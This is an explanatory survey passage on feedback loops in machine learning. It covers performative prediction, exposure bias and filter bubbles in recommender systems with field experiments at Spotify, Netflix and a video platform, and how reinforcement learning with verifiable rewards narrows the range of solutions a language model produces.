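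Small tests lead to the optimum only if the performative risk has a single valley. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that the risk is convex, and so has no false valleys, if γ − 2εβ is at least zero and the map satisfies *mixture dominance*. This condition means that a model's loss on the population produced by a blend of two models is no higher than the average of its losses on the two models' separate populations, weighted in the same proportions as the blend. The stocking example satisfies mixture dominance, so the seller can rely on small tests if the response is below 0.5. Retraining has a weaker requirement and converges for any response below 1.

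Every test is a real deployment, and testing each parameter of a model separately would take at least as many deployments as there are parameters. The organisation also has to wait for people to react. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to a new navigation model within hours, while loan applicants may take years.

*Bandit methods* explore more widely and can cope with several valleys. They use the records from each deployment, on which the organisation can calculate the loss of any other model. If it also knows a limit on the population's sensitivity, it can work out how much better that other model could possibly do when deployed. For example, suppose a seller with a stock of 1 sees demand of 1.25 and knows that demand rises by at most a quarter of any increase in stock. Demand at a stock of 4 can't exceed 2, so profit there can't exceed zero, and the seller can rule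 out that stock without trying it.

This saves many trials when people respond weakly, but the guarantees become poor for large models. The regret bound that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report grows with the number of deployments *T* as

*T*^((*d* + 1)/(*d* + 2)),

where *d* measures the complexity of the search and is at most the number of parameters. With *d* = 1, halving the average regret takes eight times as many deployments. With *d* = 8, it takes about a thousand times as many. A fitted distribution map needs much less data if its form is roughly right.

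Another option is to keep part of the population free of the model's influence. Fybish and Susnjak describe *hold-out sets*, such as a group of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. The model doesn't affect these patients' outcomes, so developers can retrain on them without mistaking its effects for facts about the patients. But some of those patients may miss a treatment that the model would have recommended. A hold-out set also doesn't show how people would respond to a different model.

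### Evidence from deployed systems

Almost all tests of these methods simulate how people respond. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) used real credit records but simulated applicants' responses with a formula. Each applicant shifted certain features, such as the number of open credit lines, in proportion to the model's weights on them, and the shift never affected whether the applicant defaulted. Many later studies copied this design.

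When they wrote their survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a series of deployed models. Each deployment would show the population's response to only one model, and collecting enough responses could be very expensive or unethical. They also question whether retraining to convergence is practical outside a simulation, since it needs many records from every deployed model. Fybish and Susnjak's review of 84 works lists a limitation for every remedy it covers, including assumptions that may not hold in practice and experiments that may be unethical.

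Simulations can confirm that an algorithm works when people respond to it as assumed, but not that loan applicants or patients do respond that way, or that ε is small enough for retraining to converge. An organisation would have to estimate ε by deploying different models. The theorem also requires strong convexity in the parameters, which excludes most neural networks. A later version by Mofakhami and others replaces this requirement with a condition on the model's predictions that such networks can meet more easily.

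The few studies that use real outcomes address narrower questions. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses data on job-training programmes, where predictions influence who gets a place, to illustrate limits on how well a model's results carry over to new people. The paper identifies a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts, which makes it look accurate, while the wider population does the opposite.

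Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe a test of an early-warning system for school dropout used across Wisconsin. If the warnings helped, they should have lowered the dropout rate among students with high predicted risk. Such a test can detect whether a deployed model changed outcomes, but not whether repeated retraining would converge or whether a model the state never deployed would have kept more students in school.

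## Feedback loops in recommender systems

Online platforms can supply some of the evidence that research on performative prediction lacks, because they retrain their models often and can run experiments on millions of people. A *recommender system* is the software that chooses which films, songs, products or videos to show each user. Recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). A recommender learns mainly from what users do with the items it has already shown them, so it trains on self-censored data.

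### How a ranking comes to look like a preference

A typical recommender scores many items for each user, sorts them by score and shows the top few. It records the user's clicks, plays or purchases, and its developers retrain it on those records. But users click on an item only if they notice it and want it. Suppose 90% of users look at the first item in a list and 15% get as far as the tenth. If 10% of users would want the first item and 20% would want the tenth, then 9% click on the first and 3% on the tenth. A system that treats clicks as a measure of preference will rate the first item three times as highly as the tenth, although half as many users would want it. It will then keep the first item at the top, where it continues to get more clicks. Researchers call this distortion *exposure bias*.

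An item that never appears is in the same position as the loan applicants whom a lender always refuses. Suppose the system assumes that 5% of viewers will click on a new video and gives this assumption as much weight as 100 real showings. Its established videos get clicks from 10% of viewers. The new video would get 12%, but the system ranks it below the others and never finds out. A short trial might not rescue it. After 100 showings and 12 clicks, the estimate would be

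(5 + 12)/(100 + 100) = 8.5%,

which is still too low. At 12 clicks per 100, the video would need about 250 showings before its estimate passed 10%. The system's caution is sensible if most new videos are poor, but it hides the good ones too.

Exposure bias also affects how companies compare recommenders. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that a test on old records favours systems similar to the one that produced those records. A new system gets no credit for recommending items that the old system didn't show, because users had no chance to click on them.

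### Exposure, taste and sameness

A user may watch only cooking videos because the system recommends nothing else, or because they have lost interest in everything else. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa et al., 2019) calls the limited selection a *filter bubble* and the change of interest an *echo chamber*. The platform's records can look the same in both cases. More varied recommendations would immediately restore variety in what the user watches if the cause is limited selection, but might not if the user's tastes have changed.

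A recommender can also narrow each person's choices without making different people's choices more alike, or do the opposite. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, gives the example of four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender gets all four to consume just A and B, each user has more variety than before, but they all consume the same items and nobody consumes C or D. Conversely, if a recommender gives each listener little besides their favourite genre, and those genres differ, each listener's variety can fall while listeners become less alike.

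### Simulated users whose tastes never change

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users to find out what retraining does when tastes stay fixed. Ten new items appeared in every round, and each user chose one item they had not chosen before. On average, users could see 98% of an item's true value to them. They also favoured items near the top of the list. To be chosen over the first item, the tenth had to look about six times as appealing.

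The simulation compared six ways of ranking items. One ranked them by overall popularity. *Content filtering* matched items' attributes to the user's past choices, *social filtering* used the choices of the user's friends, and *matrix factorisation* inferred hidden tastes from patterns in everyone's choices. The other two were benchmarks, one a random order and the other an "ideal" order based on each item's true value to the user. Chaney and colleagues ran every simulation with ten random seeds and averaged the results.

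The simulations used two training schedules. In one, users saw only new items for 50 rounds, the system trained once, and the simulation continued for another 50 rounds. In the other, the system began training after ten rounds and retrained on all past data in each of the remaining 90.

To measure sameness, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the system considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. If two users have each chosen ten items and four are the same, the overlap is 4/16, or 25%. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same pair would have had with ideal recommendations.

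When the systems were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they should have been, but the excess soon disappeared. When the systems were retrained in every round, the excess grew under all of them except the one that made random recommendations, and users got no matching gain in value. Even randomly paired users became too alike, with popularity ranking having the largest effect on them and content filtering the smallest. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to those of the user they were paired with, which suggests that people with unusual tastes benefit least.

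Users' tastes were assumed to be fixed, so exposure alone must have produced this similarity. Users chose items near the top of their lists, and the system used those choices as evidence of their tastes when it made the next lists.

Retraining may not explain the whole difference between the schedules, though. The retrained system had ten rounds of data free of its own influence and then influenced users for 90 rounds, while the system trained once had 50 rounds of each. The system trained once could also recommend only items that existed when it was trained. Since users never chose the same item twice, its best suggestions gradually ran out.

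Feedback can also make an item's success a matter of luck. In simulations from *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022), retraining on users' choices led to wrong recommendations and made an item's popularity vary widely from one run to the next. The urn model of police patrols behaves similarly.

### When exposure changes tastes

Jiang and colleagues studied what happens if recommendations change people's interests. In their model, a user whose interest in a topic is μ clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). In one version, each click raises μ by 0.01 and each showing without a click lowers it by 0.01.

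Two users who start almost alike, at μ = 0.1 and μ = −0.1, will probably end up at opposite extremes. The first has a 52.5% chance of clicking, so their interest tends to rise, which makes further clicks more likely. Under these rules, their interest has about an 84% chance of growing without limit. The second has a 47.5% chance of clicking, and their interest has only about a 16% chance of growing without limit; otherwise, they lose interest altogether.

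Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests *degenerate* if those interests move arbitrarily far from where they started. They prove that this happens under mild conditions if the system shows the same item forever. A stronger version, in which interest never returns, requires that very high interest tends to keep rising and very low interest tends to keep falling.

Real users may not behave like this. In a simpler version of the model, each showing multiplies interest by 1 + *k*. With *k* = 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings. With *k* = −0.1, which could describe someone who gets tired of a topic, it falls to 0.35 after the same number of showings and keeps shrinking towards zero.

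If exposure does strengthen interests, a more accurate recommender makes the problem worse. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at a time. A system that was always given the user's current interests drove them to extremes faster than two systems that had to estimate them by exploring. Random recommendations were slowest. Adding a little noise to the accurate system sped up the process, because it occasionally showed items whose appeal grew faster than that of the current favourites. More noise slowed it again.

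In the simulations, a steady supply of new items stopped the drift for systems that explored or chose at random, because they no longer had to show any item indefinitely. It didn't stop the drift for the accurate system, which left out most of the new items and kept showing the old favourites.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, applied the idea to matrix factorisation, in which a reaction to one item also changes the predictions for similar items. The system gives each item a score *s* and predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). They assume that exposure pushes the user's true probability further from 50% than the prediction. For positive scores, it is

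σ(*s*) + γ × (1 − σ(*s*)) × 2.33*s* × e^(−*s*²),

where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the user is influenced.

With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like an item, but the user likes it 79% of the time. The system raises the score to match, and the user's preference rises above it again. At a score of 2, the prediction is 88.1% and the actual rate is 88.6%, so the score keeps rising, but more slowly. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, provided the items are varied enough, the system settles only if every score is exactly zero. From any other starting point, the user's profile keeps getting more extreme and the system never reaches performative stability.

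In another simulation, users were drawn to a rare kind of content. Even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, it took up a growing share of their recommendations. The recommendations reached it through ordinary items that appealed to the same users.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that exposure strengthens users' preferences enough to keep them always ahead of the system's prediction. Under that assumption, the prediction can never catch up. Only data from real users can show whether exposure has this effect.

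### What happened to real users

Holtz and colleagues ran an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app offered some of them ten podcasts chosen from their music listening and demographic details. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, sex and country.

Personalised recommendations raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 29%. Among people who would have streamed something either way, the recommendations reduced the variety of podcast categories in each person's listening by about 11%. Variety was measured by *entropy*, which is higher when listening is spread more evenly over more categories. Differences between listeners grew by 6%.

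The greater differences between listeners are consistent with the simulations by Chaney and colleagues because the two studies used different baselines. The simulations compared users' similarity with what it would be under ideal recommendations, while Spotify's control group saw popularity lists. In the simulations, popularity lists made users more alike than any other system did, so replacing them with personal recommendations should make people less alike, as it did on Spotify.

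The experiment did not test retraining, because Spotify kept the recommendations fixed throughout. It also provides little evidence of lasting changes in taste. Personalisation slightly reduced the variety of podcasts people found elsewhere in the app, but most effects shrank quickly or disappeared after the experiment. Two weeks may be too short for tastes to change.

Other studies disagree about how personalisation affects variety. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Claussen and others in which personalisation also narrowed individual choices, and one by Lee and Hosanagar in which it left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher but reduced variety overall. They also describe observational data from Spotify, in which listeners whose habits became more varied did so by relying less on recommendations. Listeners with more varied habits were also less likely to leave, though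 this doesn't prove that variety kept them there.

A much larger experiment at Netflix points towards less concentration. From February to April 2025, about 8.6 million subscribers received either a frozen version of the recommender or the normal one, which Netflix kept improving. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, found that the improvements shifted viewing away from the top 5% of titles. Most of the shifted viewing went to titles in the next 45%, and the less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. The improvements reduced the concentration of viewing, measured by the sum of the titles' squared shares, by 1.2%. Subscribers with the improved version watched 1.2% more distinct titles and spent 0.37% more time viewing.

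Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests a popular title when it can't predict what a user would like best. A better algorithm gets more information from the same data, so it does this less often. Moderately popular titles benefit most, because they have enough viewing data for the algorithm to identify people who would like them. Obscure titles have too little data for this, which fits the prediction that an unseen item tends to stay unseen.

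The Netflix result shows that recommendations don't have to become more concentrated as a system develops. But it compares newer algorithms with older ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining one algorithm on its own results.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation based on real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. They retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years and varied how often users followed the recommendations. Each user's choices became less varied over time, whichever recommender they used, but this also happened when users never followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the only cause. Part of the reason may be the simulation's rule for unaided choices, which drew 40% of the options from the user's own past favourites and another 40% from items popular with everyone.

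Simulated Amazon shoppers grew more alike, especially if they followed recommendations often, while Last.fm listeners did not. The Gini coefficient of purchases is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items take nearly all sales. With one algorithm, it was 0.71 on Amazon if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everyone did. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on Last.fm to its much sparser data, in which users' histories overlap less.

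Some direct field evidence indicates that temporary behaviour can have lasting effects through a recommender's training data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with a temporary campaign intended to promote social good. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign, and afterwards their feeds contained a different mix of categories and they used the platform more. On Spotify, where the recommendations did not update, the effects of another intervention mostly faded. This contrast suggests that the campaign's effects lasted because of what the model had learned more than because of any change in users' tastes, but the two platforms and interventions differ in many other ways.

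The field evidence supports some parts of the simulations better than others. Recommendations clearly change what people consume and can narrow individual choices. But people did not become more alike on Spotify, and viewing became less concentrated at Netflix. None of these experiments followed real users for years while a company retrained one system and kept an identical one unchanged.

### Why exploration looks unprofitable

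A platform can learn about neglected items by showing them to some users. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google, on a short-video platform with billions of users, in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. They report that ordinary experiments on exploration often find no change or a loss in engagement, and that recommending uncertain items often reduces engagement in the short term. They do not say how large this reduction is.

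Ordinary experiments can't measure the full benefit of exploration. Suppose exploration reduces each participating user's viewing by one minute a day, but the good videos found this way eventually add two minutes a day for everyone on the platform. Both groups in the experiment get the two extra minutes because they choose from the same catalogue. The exploring group still watches one minute less than the other, so the experiment shows a loss even though everyone watches more than before.

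Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. In each group, 5% of users could see only their own 5% of the catalogue, so one group's discoveries could not reach the other. The control group used the normal recommender, while the other group used one that reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it competed for places normally. The table shows how many more videos succeeded after that point.

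| Positive reactions received | Time allowed | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +59% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +54% |

With exploration, about 50% more videos reached even the highest level, so it did more than give weak videos a brief audience. The gap in early successes also widened over time because creators in the exploring group produced more videos that found an audience.

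Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger supply of successful videos by hiding a random share of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. The loss was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that found an audience. This suggests that exploration should help users in the long run, but the evidence is indirect. Hiding random videos also removes popular ones, and losing old favourites may affect users more than gaining newly discovered videos.

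### Ranking by uncertainty

Reserving places for new videos treats them all alike. A more selective method gives extra chances to videos whose appeal is uncertain. Su and colleagues used *Thompson sampling*, which draws each video's score at random from the range of values that are plausible given the data and ranks the videos by these scores.

Suppose an established video has an estimated score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new one has a score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ordinary ranking by estimated score would always put the established video first. With Thompson sampling, the new one comes first about 16% of the time. If further showings confirm its score of 0.5 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the system has learned enough about the new video to stop exploring it and will almost never put it first again.

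To calculate the uncertainty, the system describes each pairing of a user and a video by a list of 128 numbers, φ, taken from the last layer of its neural network. The variance of the score is

σ² × φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ,

where σ² is the noise in the data (a different σ from the one in the click formula) and Σ summarises all the pairings in the training data. The variance is small if the system has seen many similar pairings and large if it has seen few. In practice, the system was more uncertain about newer and less popular videos, as one would hope.

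In a six-week experiment, this method increased positive reactions to new videos by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how recent the videos were. Users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. In a separate experiment with a divided catalogue, the number of videos that succeeded within a week rose by 5% to 6%. This gain was much smaller than the one from reserved places, but the method improved user satisfaction even in an ordinary experiment, which suggests that exploration doesn't always have a noticeable short-run downside.

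Su and colleagues also tested whether exploration produces better training data. Usually all versions of a recommender train on the same pool of records, so nobody can tell which records helped. Su and colleagues instead trained one model on records from users served with exploration and another on records from users served without it, then used both to serve recommendations without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploration data, and its advantage was still growing after three months. Since the two models differed only in their training data, this is good evidence that the recommender's self-censored records were limiting its performance.

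### Weighting and limits on content

Platforms can also try to correct their existing records with inverse propensity weighting, though this can't help an item that had no chance of appearing. In a brief, preliminary trial with their simulated users, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users less alike and raise the value they got, even with repeated retraining. They also recommend that platforms log which recommendations were displayed when users made their choices, since later corrections depend on this information. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* proposes a different training method that made recommendations more accurate and stable in simulation.

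Another option is to limit how much of one kind of content a user sees. Kalimeris and colleagues tried this on a Facebook video service. They selected users for whom more than a quarter of the videos in a week contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For about 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Another 37,000 received their usual recommendations. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions increased by up to 2%.

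The limit therefore didn't reduce engagement in the short run. A more general diversity rule still might, because users may have been especially glad to see less of this particular content. The experiment also can't show whether earlier recommendations had changed anyone's tastes. Netflix got a wider spread of viewing without any diversity rule, since none of the changes it tested targeted titles by popularity.

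## How reinforcement learning narrows a language model

A language model in training gets marks only for the answers it writes, just as a recommender gets reactions only to the items it shows. Companies improve such models at mathematics and programming by having them attempt problems, grading the attempts automatically, and making successful answers more likely. The grader could mark any solution immediately, whereas a lender has to wait years for an outcome. But if the model rarely tries a good method, its training data will still contain almost no examples of it.

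### Sampling, grading and updating

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to these values. The model's policy consists of these probabilities, so it gives some chance to every possible answer to a problem. Reinforcement learning starts from a *base model*, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents.

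*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses problems whose answers a program can check, by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code on tests. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, say eight, and the checker gives each one a reward *r* of 1 or 0. An answer's *advantage* is

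*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − the group's mean reward)/(the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The software changes the model's parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The updated model then writes the next group. This is called *on-policy training* because every answer comes from the current version of the model.

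If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so training on the problem does not change the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from. A group of all-correct answers also gives no signal, but the model has little left to learn from that problem.

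### A route that the model seldom tries

Suppose there are two ways to solve a problem. The model takes route A with probability 0.20 and route B with probability 0.01, and is otherwise wrong. A group of eight answers includes route A at least once with probability

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83,

and misses route B with probability

0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92.

Route B does not simply stay where it was when a group misses it, because all the probabilities have to add up to one. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, worked out the policy towards which each group pulls the model. If an answer appears *Nᵢ* times in a group of *G*, its target probability is proportional to

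old probability × exp(*NᵢAᵢ*/(β*G*)),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its old policy. An answer that does not appear has an *Nᵢ* of zero, so it gains or loses only when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

Take a group with two correct answers by route A and six wrong ones, and set β to 1. If the six wrong answers are all different and each had a probability of 0.01, the target for route A is 0.28 and the target for route B falls to 0.009. If the six wrong answers are all the same mistake, with a probability of 0.79, penalising it frees so much probability that route B's target rises to 0.012, even though no answer in the group used route B. Fan and colleagues proved that the unsampled answers must lose probability if every correct answer in a mixed group was already more likely than every wrong one. This condition is common once a model is good at a problem.

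About one group in thirteen contains route B, which then gets the same advantage as any other correct answer. Whether these boosts make up for the losses depends on the average over all possible groups.

### The average update favours the likelier route

In a simplified model, each answer has its own adjustable score *sᵢ*, and the *softmax* formula turns scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*)/Σ exp(*sⱼ*).

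Let *J* be the total probability of a correct answer, which is also the average reward. The slope of *J* with respect to an answer's score is

*pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *J*).

For route A this is 0.20 × 0.79 = 0.158, and for route B it is 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.0079. Both routes are correct, but A's score rises twenty times as fast. The ratio of their probabilities depends on the gap between their scores, so A becomes increasingly likely relative to B. Sampling an unlimited number of answers would remove the bad luck but not this bias.

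The next table shows the results of following the slope exactly, counting all the wrong answers as a single answer. The last column shows what route B's probability would be if the two routes had kept their original ratio.

| Chance of a correct answer | Route A | Route B | Ratio of A to B | Route B at the original ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20.0% | 1.0% | 20 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 1.3% | 38 | 2.4% |
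| 90% | 89.2% | 0.8% | 111 | 4.3% |
| 99% | 98.7% | 0.3% | 368 | 4.7% |

Route B's probability rises slightly at first, while the wrong answer is losing probability quickly, and then falls. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small test with three correct tokens. The most likely of the three became increasingly likely relative to the others, while the total probability of a correct choice stayed high. Once the rarer tokens were very unlikely to appear in a group, they got almost no further updates and could not recover.

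A different training goal would preserve the ratio. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the base policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(*y*) × ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where the sum runs over all answers *y*. Some developers subtract β times this quantity from the average reward. The policy with the highest total is then proportional to

π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

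Routes A and B both earn a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. With β at 0.17, the model answers correctly about 99% of the time and still uses route B in 4.7% of its answers. Fan and colleagues proved that this ideal policy never makes a correct answer less likely than before.

Actual training has to approach that policy using small groups of samples, and many developers set the KL penalty very low or leave it out. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also finds a theoretical limit: when there are several equally good actions and one bad one, a policy trained with a KL penalty can't end up more varied than it started.

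### Counting what a model can still solve

Losing route B does no harm on this problem, because route A nearly always works. The loss matters if the model also stops using route B on problems where route A fails. Researchers look for such losses by giving a model many tries at each problem and checking whether any of them succeeds.

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability *p*,

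pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A 2% chance per try becomes a 99.4% chance in 256 tries. In practice, researchers sample *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that include a correct one:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If one answer in four is correct, pass@2 is 50%.

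Training can improve a model's results when it gets one attempt at each problem but worsen them when it gets many. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and after training it always solves 40 of them and never solves the other 60. Its average success rate on one attempt (pass@1) rises from 2% to 40%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 99% to 40%.

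### Entropy collapse

Researchers also track how much randomness is left in the policy, usually by measuring the entropy of the next token, −Σ *p* ln *p*. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If one of them takes 97% of the probability and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17. *Entropy collapse* is a rapid fall in entropy that leaves the policy sampling few alternatives.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without any measure to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy *R* followed the entropy *H* closely:

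*R* = −*a* × exp(*H*) + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and its training data. When the entropy reaches zero, accuracy can't rise above *b* − *a*. Using only the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues predicted the final accuracy of one family of models to within about half a percentage point in mathematics and two points in programming. They don't consider the formula universal, since other researchers had seen different patterns with other models and data.

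Reinforcement learning narrows a language model through the same preference for likely answers as in the two-route example. Entropy falls when training reinforces a token that was already likely and rises when it reinforces a rare one, and most of the successful tokens in a sample are likely ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main source of the collapse in entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. Some models have too little entropy before reinforcement learning begins. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu) traces this to excessive earlier training on examples.

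However, token entropy is an imperfect warning sign. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the entropy of the final answers. Training a 32-billion-parameter model raised its average token entropy from 0.18 to 0.29 but lowered its answer entropy from 1.61 to 0.61. The model varied its wording more but reached fewer different answers.

### Breadth before and after training

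In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning could solve problems that their base models could not. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
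|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps raised single-try accuracy on new problems by 15 points and reduced breadth by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised that accuracy by about three points and reduced breadth by more than four. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising quickly throughout, so a developer who watched only that measure would have seen no reason to stop.

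Given many tries, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that training had mostly selected from what the base model could already write. Loss of randomness explained only part of the narrowing. When they made the trained model's sampling more random to match the base model's entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A small KL penalty left single-try accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

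Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained three models and tested each on four mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy with a single try rose in all 12 pairings of model and benchmark. With the largest number of tries, the trained model did worse than its base model in ten pairings and better in two. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 11.6% to 29.4% with one try but fell from 66.9% to 60.7% with 256 tries.

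Nguyen and colleagues also examined why training on some problems makes others harder. After a small update on answer *y* to problem *x*, the log-probability of answer *y*′ to problem *x*′ changes by approximately

η × *K* × *A*,

where η is the step size, *A* is the advantage of *y*, and *K* measures how similar the parameter changes are that would make the two answers more likely. If the changes conflict, *K* is negative, and reinforcing one correct answer makes the other less likely. The more of this interference they measured between two stages of training, the more pass@128 tended to fall.

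The Qwen2.5-Math models can solve problems either in ordinary prose or by writing code. Prose was more accurate on the training problems, and as training went on the model used code less and less, as in the two-route example. But code had been more accurate on the Minerva questions, and the model carried its preference for prose over to them.

The size of the loss varies widely. Wu and colleagues gave models thousands of tries at most problems, then counted the correct solutions that only the base model found as losses and those that only the trained model found as gains. All eight trained models lost more than they gained. However, a 14-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA lost only 23 of about 2,440 solutions and gained eight, while OLMo-2, a 1-billion-parameter model, lost 104 of 865 and gained 83. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of only 0.5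 points across five models. The evidence that such training seldom adds breadth is therefore stronger than the evidence that it removes much.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the training data could explain the narrowing. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one by imitating written solutions and one by reinforcement learning. Pass@256 on Minerva rose from 63% to 67% with imitation and fell to 55% with reinforcement learning. But on the two small AIME sets, it rose slightly with reinforcement learning.

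### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k doesn't prove that a model can solve a problem, because the checker tests only the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that counting correct answers without checking the reasoning makes base models look broader than they are. They counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. A second language model judged each piece of reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. When only final answers were checked, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its version trained by reinforcement learning as the number of tries grew. When the reasoning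 also had to be correct, the trained version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of tries up to 1,024.

They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. If correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does, it has a positive advantage on average, so training makes it more common. The improvement can be slow. Late in their training run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still came from faulty reasoning.

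Guessing can't account for all the narrowing. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. In a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23. For AIME 2024, the counts were five and four of six. These samples are small, but the same crossover appears in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Wen and colleagues compared only one pair of models, and found no improvement on Minerva and less obvious gains on two easier benchmarks. Their result makes AIME weak evidence of narrowing but doesn't undermine the programming results.

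### Longer training

Another objection is that most of these training runs were too short. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a run of more than 3,000 steps on five kinds of task, with several measures to keep the model exploring. The run started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. NVIDIA reports that both pass@1 and pass@k kept rising over thousands of steps, and that the trained model did well on some tasks where the base model had always failed.

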